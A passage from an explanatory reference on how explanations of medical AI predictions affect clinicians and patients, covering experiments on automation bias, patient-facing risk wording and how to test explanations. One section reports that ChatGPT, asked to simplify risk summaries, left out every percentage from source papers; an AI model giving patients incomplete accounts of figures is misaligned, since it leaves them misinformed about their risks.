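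Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove that second advantage, with mixed results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists shown the reasoning still did better. When they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit, though they note that this excludes the cases where the advice could matter most. The groups were also small, with 23 radiologists seeing the reasoning and 24 seeing only the answer, so a few unusually good readers in one group could account for part of the gap.

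### Why text misled one group and helped the other

The two experiments with text differ in almost everything except that the explanations were fluent.

| | Kayser and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Doctors and students without specialist training in radiology | Radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience |
| Task | Accept or reject one suggested finding | Type in a diagnosis |
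| Model | An image model, right 70% of the time by design | GPT-4, right 65% to 80% of the time |
| Explanation | Short text in the style of a radiology report | About 190 words of reasoning from findings to diagnosis |
| What a reader could check it against | The X-ray | The written case, the scan and textbook knowledge |
| Wrong advice | Text alone did worse than heatmaps | Reasoning did about as well as a bare answer |

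Whether readers could check the explanation probably matters most. In one of the radiology cases, a woman of 59 has a painful eye that has been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in the liver. GPT-4 starts from the long blindness, proposes a melanoma of the eye, and explains the liver masses as its spread. A radiologist can confirm each fact in the case description in a few seconds and judge from general knowledge whether the facts fit together. The text in the chest X-ray experiment described things like the location and size of a shadow. Checking that requires reading the X-ray well, which is what the participants needed help with.

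The relative skill of the model and its users also differed. GPT-4 on its own scored higher than any group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise radiologists' scores. An explanation that raises agreement will look helpful in an experiment where the model is better than its users and harmful where it is worse, even if it doesn't help people tell right advice from wrong.

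Experience also changes how people use an explanation. In dermatology experiments described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced doctors compared explanations with what they already knew, while medical students deferred more to wrong advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) likewise found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

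### Noticing that the advice is wrong

Experienced clinicians also follow wrong advice when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

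Clinicians spot a wrong suggestion more easily when it is extreme. Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors treating a mannequin as a simulated patient with sepsis. A screen displayed suggested doses, some of them unsafe, and four kinds of explanation, including feature importance. Doctors looked at the screen more when the dose was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the suggested dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be chance in so small a study.

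The doctors also ended up an average of 0.30 micrograms per kg a minute away from the unsafe vasopressor doses, compared with 0.04 for safe ones. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from the number itself. That is reassuring, but it leaves little for the explanation to add. A wrong risk prediction, such as 12% when it should be 4%, isn't obvious from the number.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn a model's weaknesses by seeing what happens to their patients. Physicians recruited online each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

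| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated by physicians: "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated by physicians: "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
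| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but physicians still judged it fairly effective, especially for patients the AI had recommended it for.

The labels made their error harder to notice because they influenced which patients physicians treated. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 recover. The same physician treated about 17 of the others and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate among treated patients was about 70% in both groups, but someone who remembers the number of recoveries rather than the rate will think the label was right. Only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug.

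The experiments didn't include explanations, and real doctors know far more about a patient than one label. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, so many may reasonably have assumed someone had. The mechanism still applies to risk scores. If a GP refers only patients with high scores, most of the cancers the GP hears about will be in those patients, and the ones the model missed will turn up later or in someone else's clinic.

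### What carries over to scores from patient records

Most of this evidence concerns images, not the tabular data used by the models this reference mainly covers. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, found only three studies of explanations for tabular data, and it reports their results for trust, not for errors caught.

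The closest test is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), in which 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictitious patients described in written histories. The researchers invented the recommendations and made one in three wrong. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). Without a recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.357.

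| Explanation shown with the recommendation | Score when the recommendation was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that it was based on the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Only the feature list, the closest thing in the experiment to a feature-importance chart, lowered clinicians' scores significantly below their unaided scores. The differences between explanation types could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that a feature list is worse than a bare recommendation. It also gives no sign that the list helped anyone catch a mistake.

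The order of the scores fits what the radiology experiments suggest about checking. In one case the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a poor choice for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Listing four true facts about the patient's history makes a recommendation look well informed, but a prescribing rule, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, at least gives the clinician something to compare the recommendation with.

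Feature-importance charts can make a wrong risk score particularly hard to spot. A heatmap can point to the wrong place, but these charts list measurements, which are usually correct. Clinicians will therefore often see accurate, medically sensible facts beside a wrong score, a situation that Kayser and colleagues call misleading. Whether the chart can expose an error depends on where the error came from.

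| Source of the error | What the chart shows | What a clinician needs in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned a false pattern, such as asthma lowering the risk of death. | A bar pointing the wrong way | General medical knowledge |
| Someone entered a wrong value. | A bar beside a value that doesn't match the patient | The true value |
| Nobody entered a symptom. | No bar, if the baseline patient lacks the symptom too | A memory of what the patient said |
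| The model overestimates risk at this hospital. | Ordinary bars | The outcomes of many patients |

A feature-importance chart is most useful for catching predictions based on wrong input values, because it shows the most influential values to the clinician, who is the person most likely to recognise an error. Named bars such as "systolic blood pressure 98" are also easier to check than a coloured patch on a scan, so clinicians may do better with charts than they did with heatmaps. None of these experiments tested this by putting wrong blood pressures in a SHAP chart.

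A sound prediction can also have an odd-looking bar in its chart, as Joyce Acorn's did for body mass index. A clinician who overrides every score with an odd-looking bar will discard good predictions as well as catch errors, so an experiment has to count both.

Some studies find that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites a study that deliberately gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and found that explanations improved their performance overall. However, the review also links this study and two others, of the 11 in that section, to over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

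### Flagging doubtful predictions

Clinicians who are given an explanation still have to work out which predictions to doubt. Software can try to do some of that for them, for example by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states who were deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made their treatment decisions less accurate, increasing both unnecessary and missed treatment. Withholding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy.

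When the software made no prediction, clinicians were more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated than when they had no software at all. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The effect appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice, so training might reduce it. A hospital that hides doubtful scores should at least replace them with a message giving the reason, such as "no score: three blood results missing".

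Another option is to show the advice with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a numerical rating averaged from three other language models and a matching traffic-light colour. They scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the advice.

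The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light is also a prediction, and it will fail when all the language models make the same mistake. A risk model built from patient records would need a different signal, such as a warning that few patients in the training data resembled the current patient.

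## Explaining a prediction to patients

A clinician who doubts a risk score can examine the patient or order a test, but a patient who reads it in a letter or an online record has only the score and whatever explanation comes with it. Patients also have different questions from clinicians. They need to know what the number means, whether they can change anything and what happens next, and a feature-importance chart does not directly show any of this.

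Few studies have examined how to explain predictions to patients. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, note that studies of methods such as SHAP have mainly tested clinicians. No study described here gave patients a chart of how each feature contributed to their own predicted risk. The closest evidence comes from lay people who imagined that a sample patient's risk was theirs, and from patients who saw their own prediction without the feature contributions.

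### Saying what 31.90% means

Joyce Acorn's screen gives her risk as 31.90%. The decimals suggest more precision than the model is likely to have, and the screen doesn't show which group the percentage refers to. A clearer version would be "Out of 100 people like you, about 32 have cancer of the stomach or gullet now, and about 68 do not." The tool also has to define "people like you" as people who gave the same answers about age, smoking, symptoms and the other things QCancer uses.

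The word "now" matters because readers don't always know what period a risk covers. Ngai and colleagues asked 15 people to explore a web page showing a risk of type 2 diabetes. Some were unsure whether the percentage was the chance of already having diabetes or of getting it later, and one asked whether it covered the next 10 years or a lifetime. Another didn't know what "T2D" stood for.

Ngai and colleagues also cite a review of ways to display medical risk. Readers generally understood tables and pictographs (grids of small figures with some coloured in) better than other formats, although they preferred bar charts. Pictographs may suit older and less numerate readers but can make them overestimate the risk.

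The same review found that people agree to a treatment more readily when they see relative risks. For Joyce, a relative risk would be alarming and much less informative than "32 in 100". If QCancer adds its features in log-odds, her risk is about 8,000 times that of the healthy 40-year-old baseline woman.

Better wording may have only a modest effect. In an eye-tracking study that Ngai and colleagues describe, people read and partly remembered their personal risk, but neither numbers nor verbal labels changed their perception of it much. They relied mostly on what they already believed.

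### Contributions as blame or as a to-do list

A feature-importance chart shows a patient's age, symptoms and habits side by side in the same colour. A clinician reads them as evidence for a diagnosis, but a patient can easily take them as a list of faults or things to fix.

| Feature in Joyce's chart | How Joyce might read it | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoking, +17.7 points | "I brought this on myself. If I stop, my risk falls to 14.2%." | The 14.2% is for a woman who has never smoked. Stopping is good for her health, but it can't remove a tumour that is already there. |
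| Indigestion, +22.1 points | "If I treat the indigestion, I'll be safer." | Indigestion is a clue, so she needs the test even if it goes away. |
| Age 65, +28.7 points | "There's nothing I can do." | Her age is a reason to have a test. |
| Body mass index 30.6, −2.2 points | "My weight protects me." | The bar doesn't show that. |

The studies in this section did not measure whether patients feel blamed, but some participants looked for advice on what to do. One person in the diabetes study complained that the page "doesn't really give you any proactive advice". Another said they couldn't get any younger and would have found advice about sugar or diet more useful. Several also struggled with the waterfall chart of contributions, which one said made sense "but not at first glance".

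The page let people change the sample patient's weight, age and smoking status and see how the predicted risk changed. At some settings, lowering the weight raised the risk, and smoking made no difference. Some participants trusted the page less as a result, and one planned to look up whether weight really had that effect. Part of the problem may be that the software kept cholesterol and other measurements fixed when the weight changed, which can create an unrealistic combination of values.

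Patients will probably treat a slider like this as health advice, whatever the developer intended. A patient-facing tool should therefore offer only changes that separate evidence, such as clinical trials, has shown to lower the risk.

Ngai and colleagues also compared how well people thought they understood the page with how well they explained it in interviews. Six of nine did better on the main display than they had expected. However, most of the 15 participants had a background in science or technology, and the researchers recruited them through friends, classmates and family. Members of the public in the QCancer experiment, by contrast, understood less than their ratings suggested.

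### "It doesn't ask about my condition"

Patients often know things about themselves that the model doesn't use. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied a public calculator that estimates the chance of a live birth over six cycles of IVF. Between 2020 and 2024, 48 patients and 14 health professionals left feedback. All the professionals found the results understandable, but 22% of the patients had difficulty.

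Apart from display problems, the most common complaint was that the calculator left out something the patient thought was important. One patient with severe endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the womb lining grows elsewhere, assumed that her real chance of a live birth was lower than the calculator's estimate. The developers had considered endometriosis and left it out because it did not significantly predict live births, but they didn't explain this in the calculator.

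Clinicians can't use a feature-importance chart to answer a patient's question about a feature outside the model, because the chart has no bar for it. Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a feature may be missing, and each needs a different answer.

| Why the feature is missing | Example | What the tool could say |
|---|---|---|
| The developers tested it and it made no clear difference. | Endometriosis | "We checked this. It did not clearly change the chance of a live birth in our data." |
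| Earlier research had ruled it out. | Past use of the contraceptive pill | "Earlier studies found that this doesn't affect the result." |
| Too few people in the data were in this situation. | A lesbian couple who went straight to IVF | "We have little data on people in your situation, so this estimate is less certain." |
| The model has no information about it. | Previous IVF cycles | "The calculator can't take this into account. Please ask your clinic." |

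Some people also found the numbers confusing or distressing. One asked why the percentage rose after each cycle. The graph shows the total chance of success so far, so it has to rise, but a reader could easily think each cycle is more likely to work than the last. Another, who had been through seven embryo transfers, described how upsetting it was to hear success rates like 83%. Adding that 17 in 100 people will not have a baby, through no fault of their own, would at least acknowledge those people.

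In a follow-up survey of 11 people with experience of IVF, those who felt they understood the graph best tended to score lower on questions with right answers and to trust the calculator more. The sample is too small to establish either pattern, but the results are another reason not to rely on patients' own ratings of their understanding.

### How explanations affected lay people judging moles

The largest experiments on explanations for the public used photographs of skin. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one with lay people and one with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

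In the first, 623 people without medical training learned the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each then classified photographs of 12 moles as melanoma or harmless. A model also classified every mole, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the model's prediction and confidence. Each of the others added a heatmap, three similar images or a short text. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the text after it was given the prediction and told to explain it, so the text supported the prediction even when the prediction was wrong.

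About half the participants judged each mole unaided before seeing the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows how many points each display added or took away, with results from the physicians' experiment in the last column.

| Shown with the prediction | Lay people, all moles | Lay people, model right | Lay people, model wrong | Physicians, all cases |
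|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Text helped lay people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Neither difference from the bare prediction was statistically significant on its own, but the total swing between right and wrong advice was significantly larger with text (34.5 points) than without it (23.2 points). This fits the chest X-ray study, in which text also made readers agree more with the software.

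People also had trouble telling good text from bad. Three dermatologists rated every explanation. When the model was right but its explanation was rated poor, lay people still gained about 9 points more from text than from similar images, and over 11 points more than from a heatmap. When the model was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

On these averages, people are more accurate with a written explanation than with the prediction alone if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal mistakes. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the model mainly reduced false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

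Participants who relied most on the model, meaning they were right only when it was right, scored 65.8% without it, compared with 72.5% for the others.

### Physicians and wrong advice

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The model was right on about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average, and its help raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

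Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same.

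The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more convincing. After adjustment for other differences, the share who were right only when the model was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure also counts people who reached a wrong answer on their own as having followed the model.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and text is not significant, with a confidence interval from about 21 points worse with text to 4 points better. Text also had one advantage: physicians who saw it were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong than they had been without the model.

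Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the model's prediction alone, a significant difference. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Seeing the model's answer first

The other participants in both of Xu and colleagues' experiments saw the model's answer together with the photograph, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. Their final accuracy was almost the same as that of people who had judged the photograph first, differing by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians. Neither difference was significant.

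Seeing the answer first may have made people follow it more. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the model was right was 8.4 points higher on average when the answer came first. Among physicians who saw text, it was 19 points higher, or 12 after adjustment for other factors. Columbia University describes this as particularly strong deference, but none of these adjusted differences was significant.

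Xu and colleagues still recommend that people commit to their own judgement first, and this takes little effort. A GP could ask Joyce about her symptoms and worries before showing her the risk score. Asking might also reveal a symptom that nobody had entered.

### Risk summaries written by language models

Clinicians already use language models to write for patients. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews tested how well ChatGPT preserves figures when it explains the risks of six procedures, including chemotherapy and X-rays. They gave it a patient leaflet, a scientific paper or both, and asked for an explanation that an average patient could understand.

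ChatGPT left out every percentage in the papers, even when a paper was its only source. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and nausea in 77%, but the summary said only that patients "may feel very tired or weak" and might have nausea. When the prompt named both documents and allowed useful details from the paper, the output included 94% of the relevant information. GPT-5 gave similar results.

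The study did not test whether patients understood the summaries, and it covered the known risks of procedures, not predictions for individuals. But it suggests that asking for simple language can remove the numbers. A language model asked to simplify Joyce's result could write that she has "a raised risk", which would be true whether her risk was 4% or 32%. Software can prevent this by inserting the sentence with the number from a template and having the language model write only the rest.

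### A version for Joyce

Patients are well placed to catch one kind of error. They can't judge whether 32% is right, but they know whether they smoke and whether they told the doctor about trouble swallowing. That is a good reason to show them the model's inputs, as a record to check instead of a ranking of causes. A doctor could discuss the result with Joyce and then give her this:

> We would like you to have an urgent test for cancer of the stomach or gullet. Out of 100 people with answers like yours, about 32 have this cancer now and about 68 do not. We used your height and weight and these answers: you are a woman of 65, you smoke 20 cigarettes a day, and you have indigestion, trouble swallowing and a poor appetite. Please tell us if anything is wrong or missing. These answers are reasons to do a test, but they don't show what caused your symptoms. We can help you stop smoking if you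 would like, but please don't delay the test. Your GP has referred you to [clinic]. If you haven't heard by [date], call [number].

The text leaves out the six contributions because Joyce doesn't need them to decide whether to have the test, and they are the part she is most likely to misread. Researchers have not tested this wording on patients.

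## Testing an explanation before and after it is put into use

Many published explanations of risk predictions have had little testing. Mesinovic and Zhu reviewed 97 clinical studies and found that few involved clinicians in validation. Researchers were also inconsistent about reporting how far raters agreed and whether results differed between groups of patients. Mesinovic and Zhu propose three levels of testing. At a minimum, developers compare the explanation with medical knowledge and ask experts to review it. At the second level, they measure how it affects clinicians' accuracy, time and confidence. At the third, they study how staff use it in practice and what happens to patients.

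The invented sentence about Joyce's damaged gullet could pass the minimum level, so developers need to check an explanation against the model before asking anyone's opinion of it.

### State what the explanation is for

A testable purpose for an explanation specifies a reader, a task and a possible result that would count as failure. "Helping clinicians understand the score" is too vague to test.

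| Purpose | Result to measure |
|---|---|
| Help GPs notice that a symptom is missing from the model's input | Share of deliberately omitted symptoms that GPs restore |
| Help nurses choose which ward patient to see first | Share of deteriorating patients seen early, and the time taken to choose |
| Help doctors justify a referral | Share of referral letters whose reasons match the calculation and the guideline |
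| Help patients decide whether to have a test | Share who can state their risk and the next step |

The developer should also write down the smallest improvement worth having and the result that would lead to dropping the explanation. Kayser and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, which stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that improved.

### Check it against the model

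The developer can rerun the model on a few hundred past patients, including some with missing results and some with extreme values. To check Occlusion-1 values, the developer resets each feature to its baseline and confirms that the change in risk equals the value shown by the bar. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline, and those estimated from random samples need a second run to see whether they change. Written explanations also need the sentence-by-sentence comparison with the attributions.

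This check should use the finished screen, because software can introduce mistakes after the calculation by rounding a number, dropping a minus sign or attaching the wrong label. There is no point in asking clinicians about the numbers until they match.

### Write questions with right answers

A good comprehension question uses known misreadings as its wrong options, so the developer can tell from a wrong answer what to fix. The four questions here are about Joyce's Occlusion-1 chart, which has a score of 31.90%.

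| Question | Right answer | Wrong options and the misreading behind each |
|---|---|---|
| What would the estimate be if Joyce had no difficulty swallowing and nothing else changed? | 1.1% | 24.4% (takes 30.8% as a relative increase). 22.1% (takes 30.8% as the symptom's share of the risk). The screen doesn't show this. |
| What would it be if she had never smoked and also had no indigestion? | The screen doesn't show this. | 0% (subtracts both bars). 9.8% (removes only the indigestion). 14.2% (removes only the smoking). |
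| If Joyce stops smoking today, what happens to the chance that she has cancer now? | It stays the same. | It falls to 14.2% (takes a contribution as the effect of quitting). It falls to about 26% (makes the same mistake with a relative reduction). The screen doesn't show this. |
| The notes are the same, but the score is 1.1% and there is no bar for difficulty swallowing. What is the likeliest reason? | Nobody entered the symptom. | The model found that it made no difference. Her other features outweighed it. The screen hides small contributions. |

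The developer can find the correct answer to the question about smoking and indigestion by running the model. If QCancer adds its features in log-odds, the answer would be about 3.7%. That is still above the 3% referral threshold, so a GP who answered 0% could make the wrong decision.

The table leaves out the question of which feature has the longest bar because most people can answer it. The answer key also has to change with the display. Clinicians can't tell from a SHAP chart what the estimate would be if the patient had no swallowing problem, so the right answer to that question becomes "The screen doesn't show this". Including that option every time keeps its presence from giving the answer away.

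Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer, because a clinician who is sure of a wrong answer is a bigger worry than one who is guessing. A few clinicians should try the questions aloud beforehand, since a confusing question can make the chart seem confusing.

### Compare the score alone, the chart, the text and both

The main experiment needs four displays: the score alone, the score with a chart, the score with text, and the score with both. Without the score-alone group, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score. The chart and the text should contain the same numbers, so that any difference in their effects comes from the format.

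Researchers also have to balance the patients across display formats. Rago and colleagues sorted their fictitious patients into low-risk and high-risk sets at the 3% threshold, then split each set into two with similar risks, so that no participant saw the same patient twice. Rotating the patients through the formats prevents an easy case from making one format look good.

A study can show each clinician one display or all four. Showing all four requires fewer clinicians, but what they learn from one display may carry over to the next. Kayser and colleagues tried to limit this by randomising the order, enforcing three-minute breaks and telling participants that each display came from a different AI model. They also doubled the pay of the best-scoring fifth to keep participants motivated through 80 cases.

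### Include wrong predictions

The clearest error to plant when testing a risk score is a wrong input. The researcher writes a symptom into the patient's notes but leaves it out of the model's data, or enters a blood result with the decimal point in the wrong place. The score is then indisputably wrong, and a participant who reads carefully has a fair chance of noticing. Errors that come from the model, such as overestimating risk in one group of patients, need separate test cases because clinicians can't catch them by checking the inputs.

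The share of wrong predictions in an experiment should be close to what clinicians will see in practice. People who see mistakes in half the cases will become more suspicious than they would be at work. But a realistic rate can make the experiment very long. If one prediction in 20 is wrong, a clinician has to judge 80 patients to see four wrong predictions. Kayser and colleagues chose 30% to include enough wrong predictions without making the model look unreliable.

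Researchers who include extra errors can correct for it afterwards:

> Overall change in correct decisions = (share of predictions that are right × change when right) + (share that are wrong × change when wrong)

Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong. If 10% of predictions in practice are wrong, accuracy rises by 1.7 points overall (2.7 − 1.0). If 30% are wrong, it falls by 0.9 points (2.1 − 3.0). This calculation counts every mistake equally, so researchers should also report missed patients and needless referrals separately.

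### Record decisions before opinions

For each patient, the software should record the decision (refer or not), the clinician's own risk estimate, the time taken and the clinician's confidence. The comprehension questions come after the last patient, because a question about a missing bar prompts clinicians to look for missing bars in later cases. Ratings of usefulness and preference come last. They are worth collecting because clinicians may ignore a display they dislike, but they can't replace the other measures.

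### How many clinicians the test needs

Suppose clinicians agree with 40% of wrong predictions when they see the score alone, and the developer wants to know whether a chart raises this to 50%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of judgements needed in each group:

> Judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.40)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384

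The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size.

These figures count only judgements of wrong predictions, and they hold only if each judgement comes from a different person. Four judgements from one clinician contain less information than four from different people, because a trusting clinician will tend to agree each time. The correction multiplies the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong cases each clinician sees and r is the correlation between one clinician's answers. With four cases and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the group needs 614 judgements, or about 154 clinicians.

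| Wrong cases per clinician | Total cases if one in five is wrong | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 384 |
| 4 | 20 | 154 |
| 8 | 40 | 116 |
| 20 | 100 | 93 |

Adding cases soon stops helping, since the group needs at least about 77 clinicians however many cases each one judges. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it is 0.4, the group with four wrong cases each would need about 211 clinicians.

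Testing all four displays would take 616 clinicians, and few developers could recruit that many. Showing each clinician more than one display reduces the number needed, because each clinician's answers can be compared with their own. If each saw two wrong predictions with the chart and two without it, 154 clinicians would be enough in total, instead of 154 in each of two groups, as long as the correlation is the same across displays. If each saw one wrong prediction with each of the four displays, the total would be about 307.

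Few published studies are this large. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, each radiologist saw four or five wrong diagnoses, and the two groups that differed most clearly had 23 and 24 people. Fredriksdotter and colleagues compared two sepsis interfaces in a study of 17 clinicians, and the Oxford ultrasound study had ten. Studies this small can detect large effects, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that an explanation is safe.

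Two of the experiments were big enough by this calculation. Jabbour and colleagues needed about 180 clinicians in each group and had about 228, who each saw three biased cases. Kayser and colleagues needed about 52 people and had 85, who each saw six wrong suggestions per display. Kayser and colleagues set their sample size by simulating the experiment with data from pilot studies, which is better than using a formula because a simulation can include differences between cases. But both studies could easily miss a smaller effect, because detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about four times as many people as detecting a rise from 40% to 50%.

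### Results that look better than they are

Ratings are the most common substitute for evidence of understanding. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians each reviewed three patients with four kinds of explanation and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. A SHAP chart of the whole dataset scored highest, at 4.5, and one clinician praised it for highlighting the main risk drivers without requiring statistical expertise. That chart ranks features across all patients, so it can't show why one patient's score is high.

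Another explanation was "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". For a patient at 20% risk, this could mean a new risk of 17% or 5%, and it could be taken as a promise about treatment. A clinician could rate it highly under any of these interpretations. Kayser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's output.

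A test that is too easy or too hard can fail to separate a good display from a poor one. When 98% of answers are right, as in the study of the sepsis test, a better design can hardly improve on that. The physicians diagnosing skin photographs were right so rarely on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Researchers should use a pilot study to find questions that about half to three-quarters of clinicians get right with the score alone or the simplest display.

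Students are easier to recruit than clinicians and are a fair choice for testing a teaching tool. But they seem more likely than experienced clinicians to follow wrong advice, and they don't know the workarounds and time limits of a real clinic. Researchers who can recruit only students should limit their conclusions to students.

Time pressure is hard to reproduce outside clinical work. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, who worried that they and their colleagues would default to an AI's decision because hospitals are so fast-paced. A vignette study without a time limit can't show whether that happens. Researchers can time clinicians at work and set the same limit in the study, or interrupt participants with a second task.

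Even asking participants about an explanation can change how they use it. Kayser and colleagues asked after each X-ray how useful the explanation had been, partly to make sure participants engaged with it. That is reasonable for comparing formats, but the participants probably read the explanations more closely than a busy doctor would.

To avoid being misled by clinicians' enthusiasm for explanations, researchers can easily include a few fake ones, such as a chart with the bars shuffled among the features. If clinicians rate the fake charts as highly as the real ones, the ratings are not evidence that the real ones help. Researchers should tell participants afterwards which explanations were fake.

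### What to report

A report of the test should give enough detail for a hospital to judge whether the result applies to its own staff. It should include the attribution rule, baseline and unit; the exact wording of the display; the participants' jobs and experience; and the share of wrong predictions and how the researchers produced them. It should give results separately for right and wrong predictions, with confidence intervals, and for groups of patients where the model might behave differently. If experts rated the explanations, the report should include how often they agreed. Mesinovic and Zhu found gaps in this kind of reporting.

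### What to log after launch

A hospital can continue the experiment by switching the explanation on in some wards before others, in random order. Staff in the wards still waiting see only the risk score, so those wards serve as a comparison. Whether or not the hospital staggers the introduction, the software should record how staff use the explanation.

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
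| How often staff open the explanation, and for how long | Whether it is worth the space on the screen |
| Decisions that go against the score, with a short reason | Whether staff disagree with the model or know something it doesn't |
| Inputs that staff correct after viewing the explanation | Errors caught |
| The exact chart and text shown, with the model version and baseline | What a clinician saw when a decision went wrong, which matters most for text that a language model writes afresh each time |
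| Patients' later diagnoses | Errors that nobody caught |

Without an audit, the number of overrides is little help in judging whether clinicians are rejecting the right scores. Suppose clinicians override 100 of 1,000 scores in a month, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. If they override at random, they will reject about five of the wrong scores. If the explanation works well, they might reject 40. An audit would distinguish these cases by checking a random sample of scores against the patients' records. At this error rate, a sample of 200 a month would contain about ten wrong scores, so a reliable answer would take many months.

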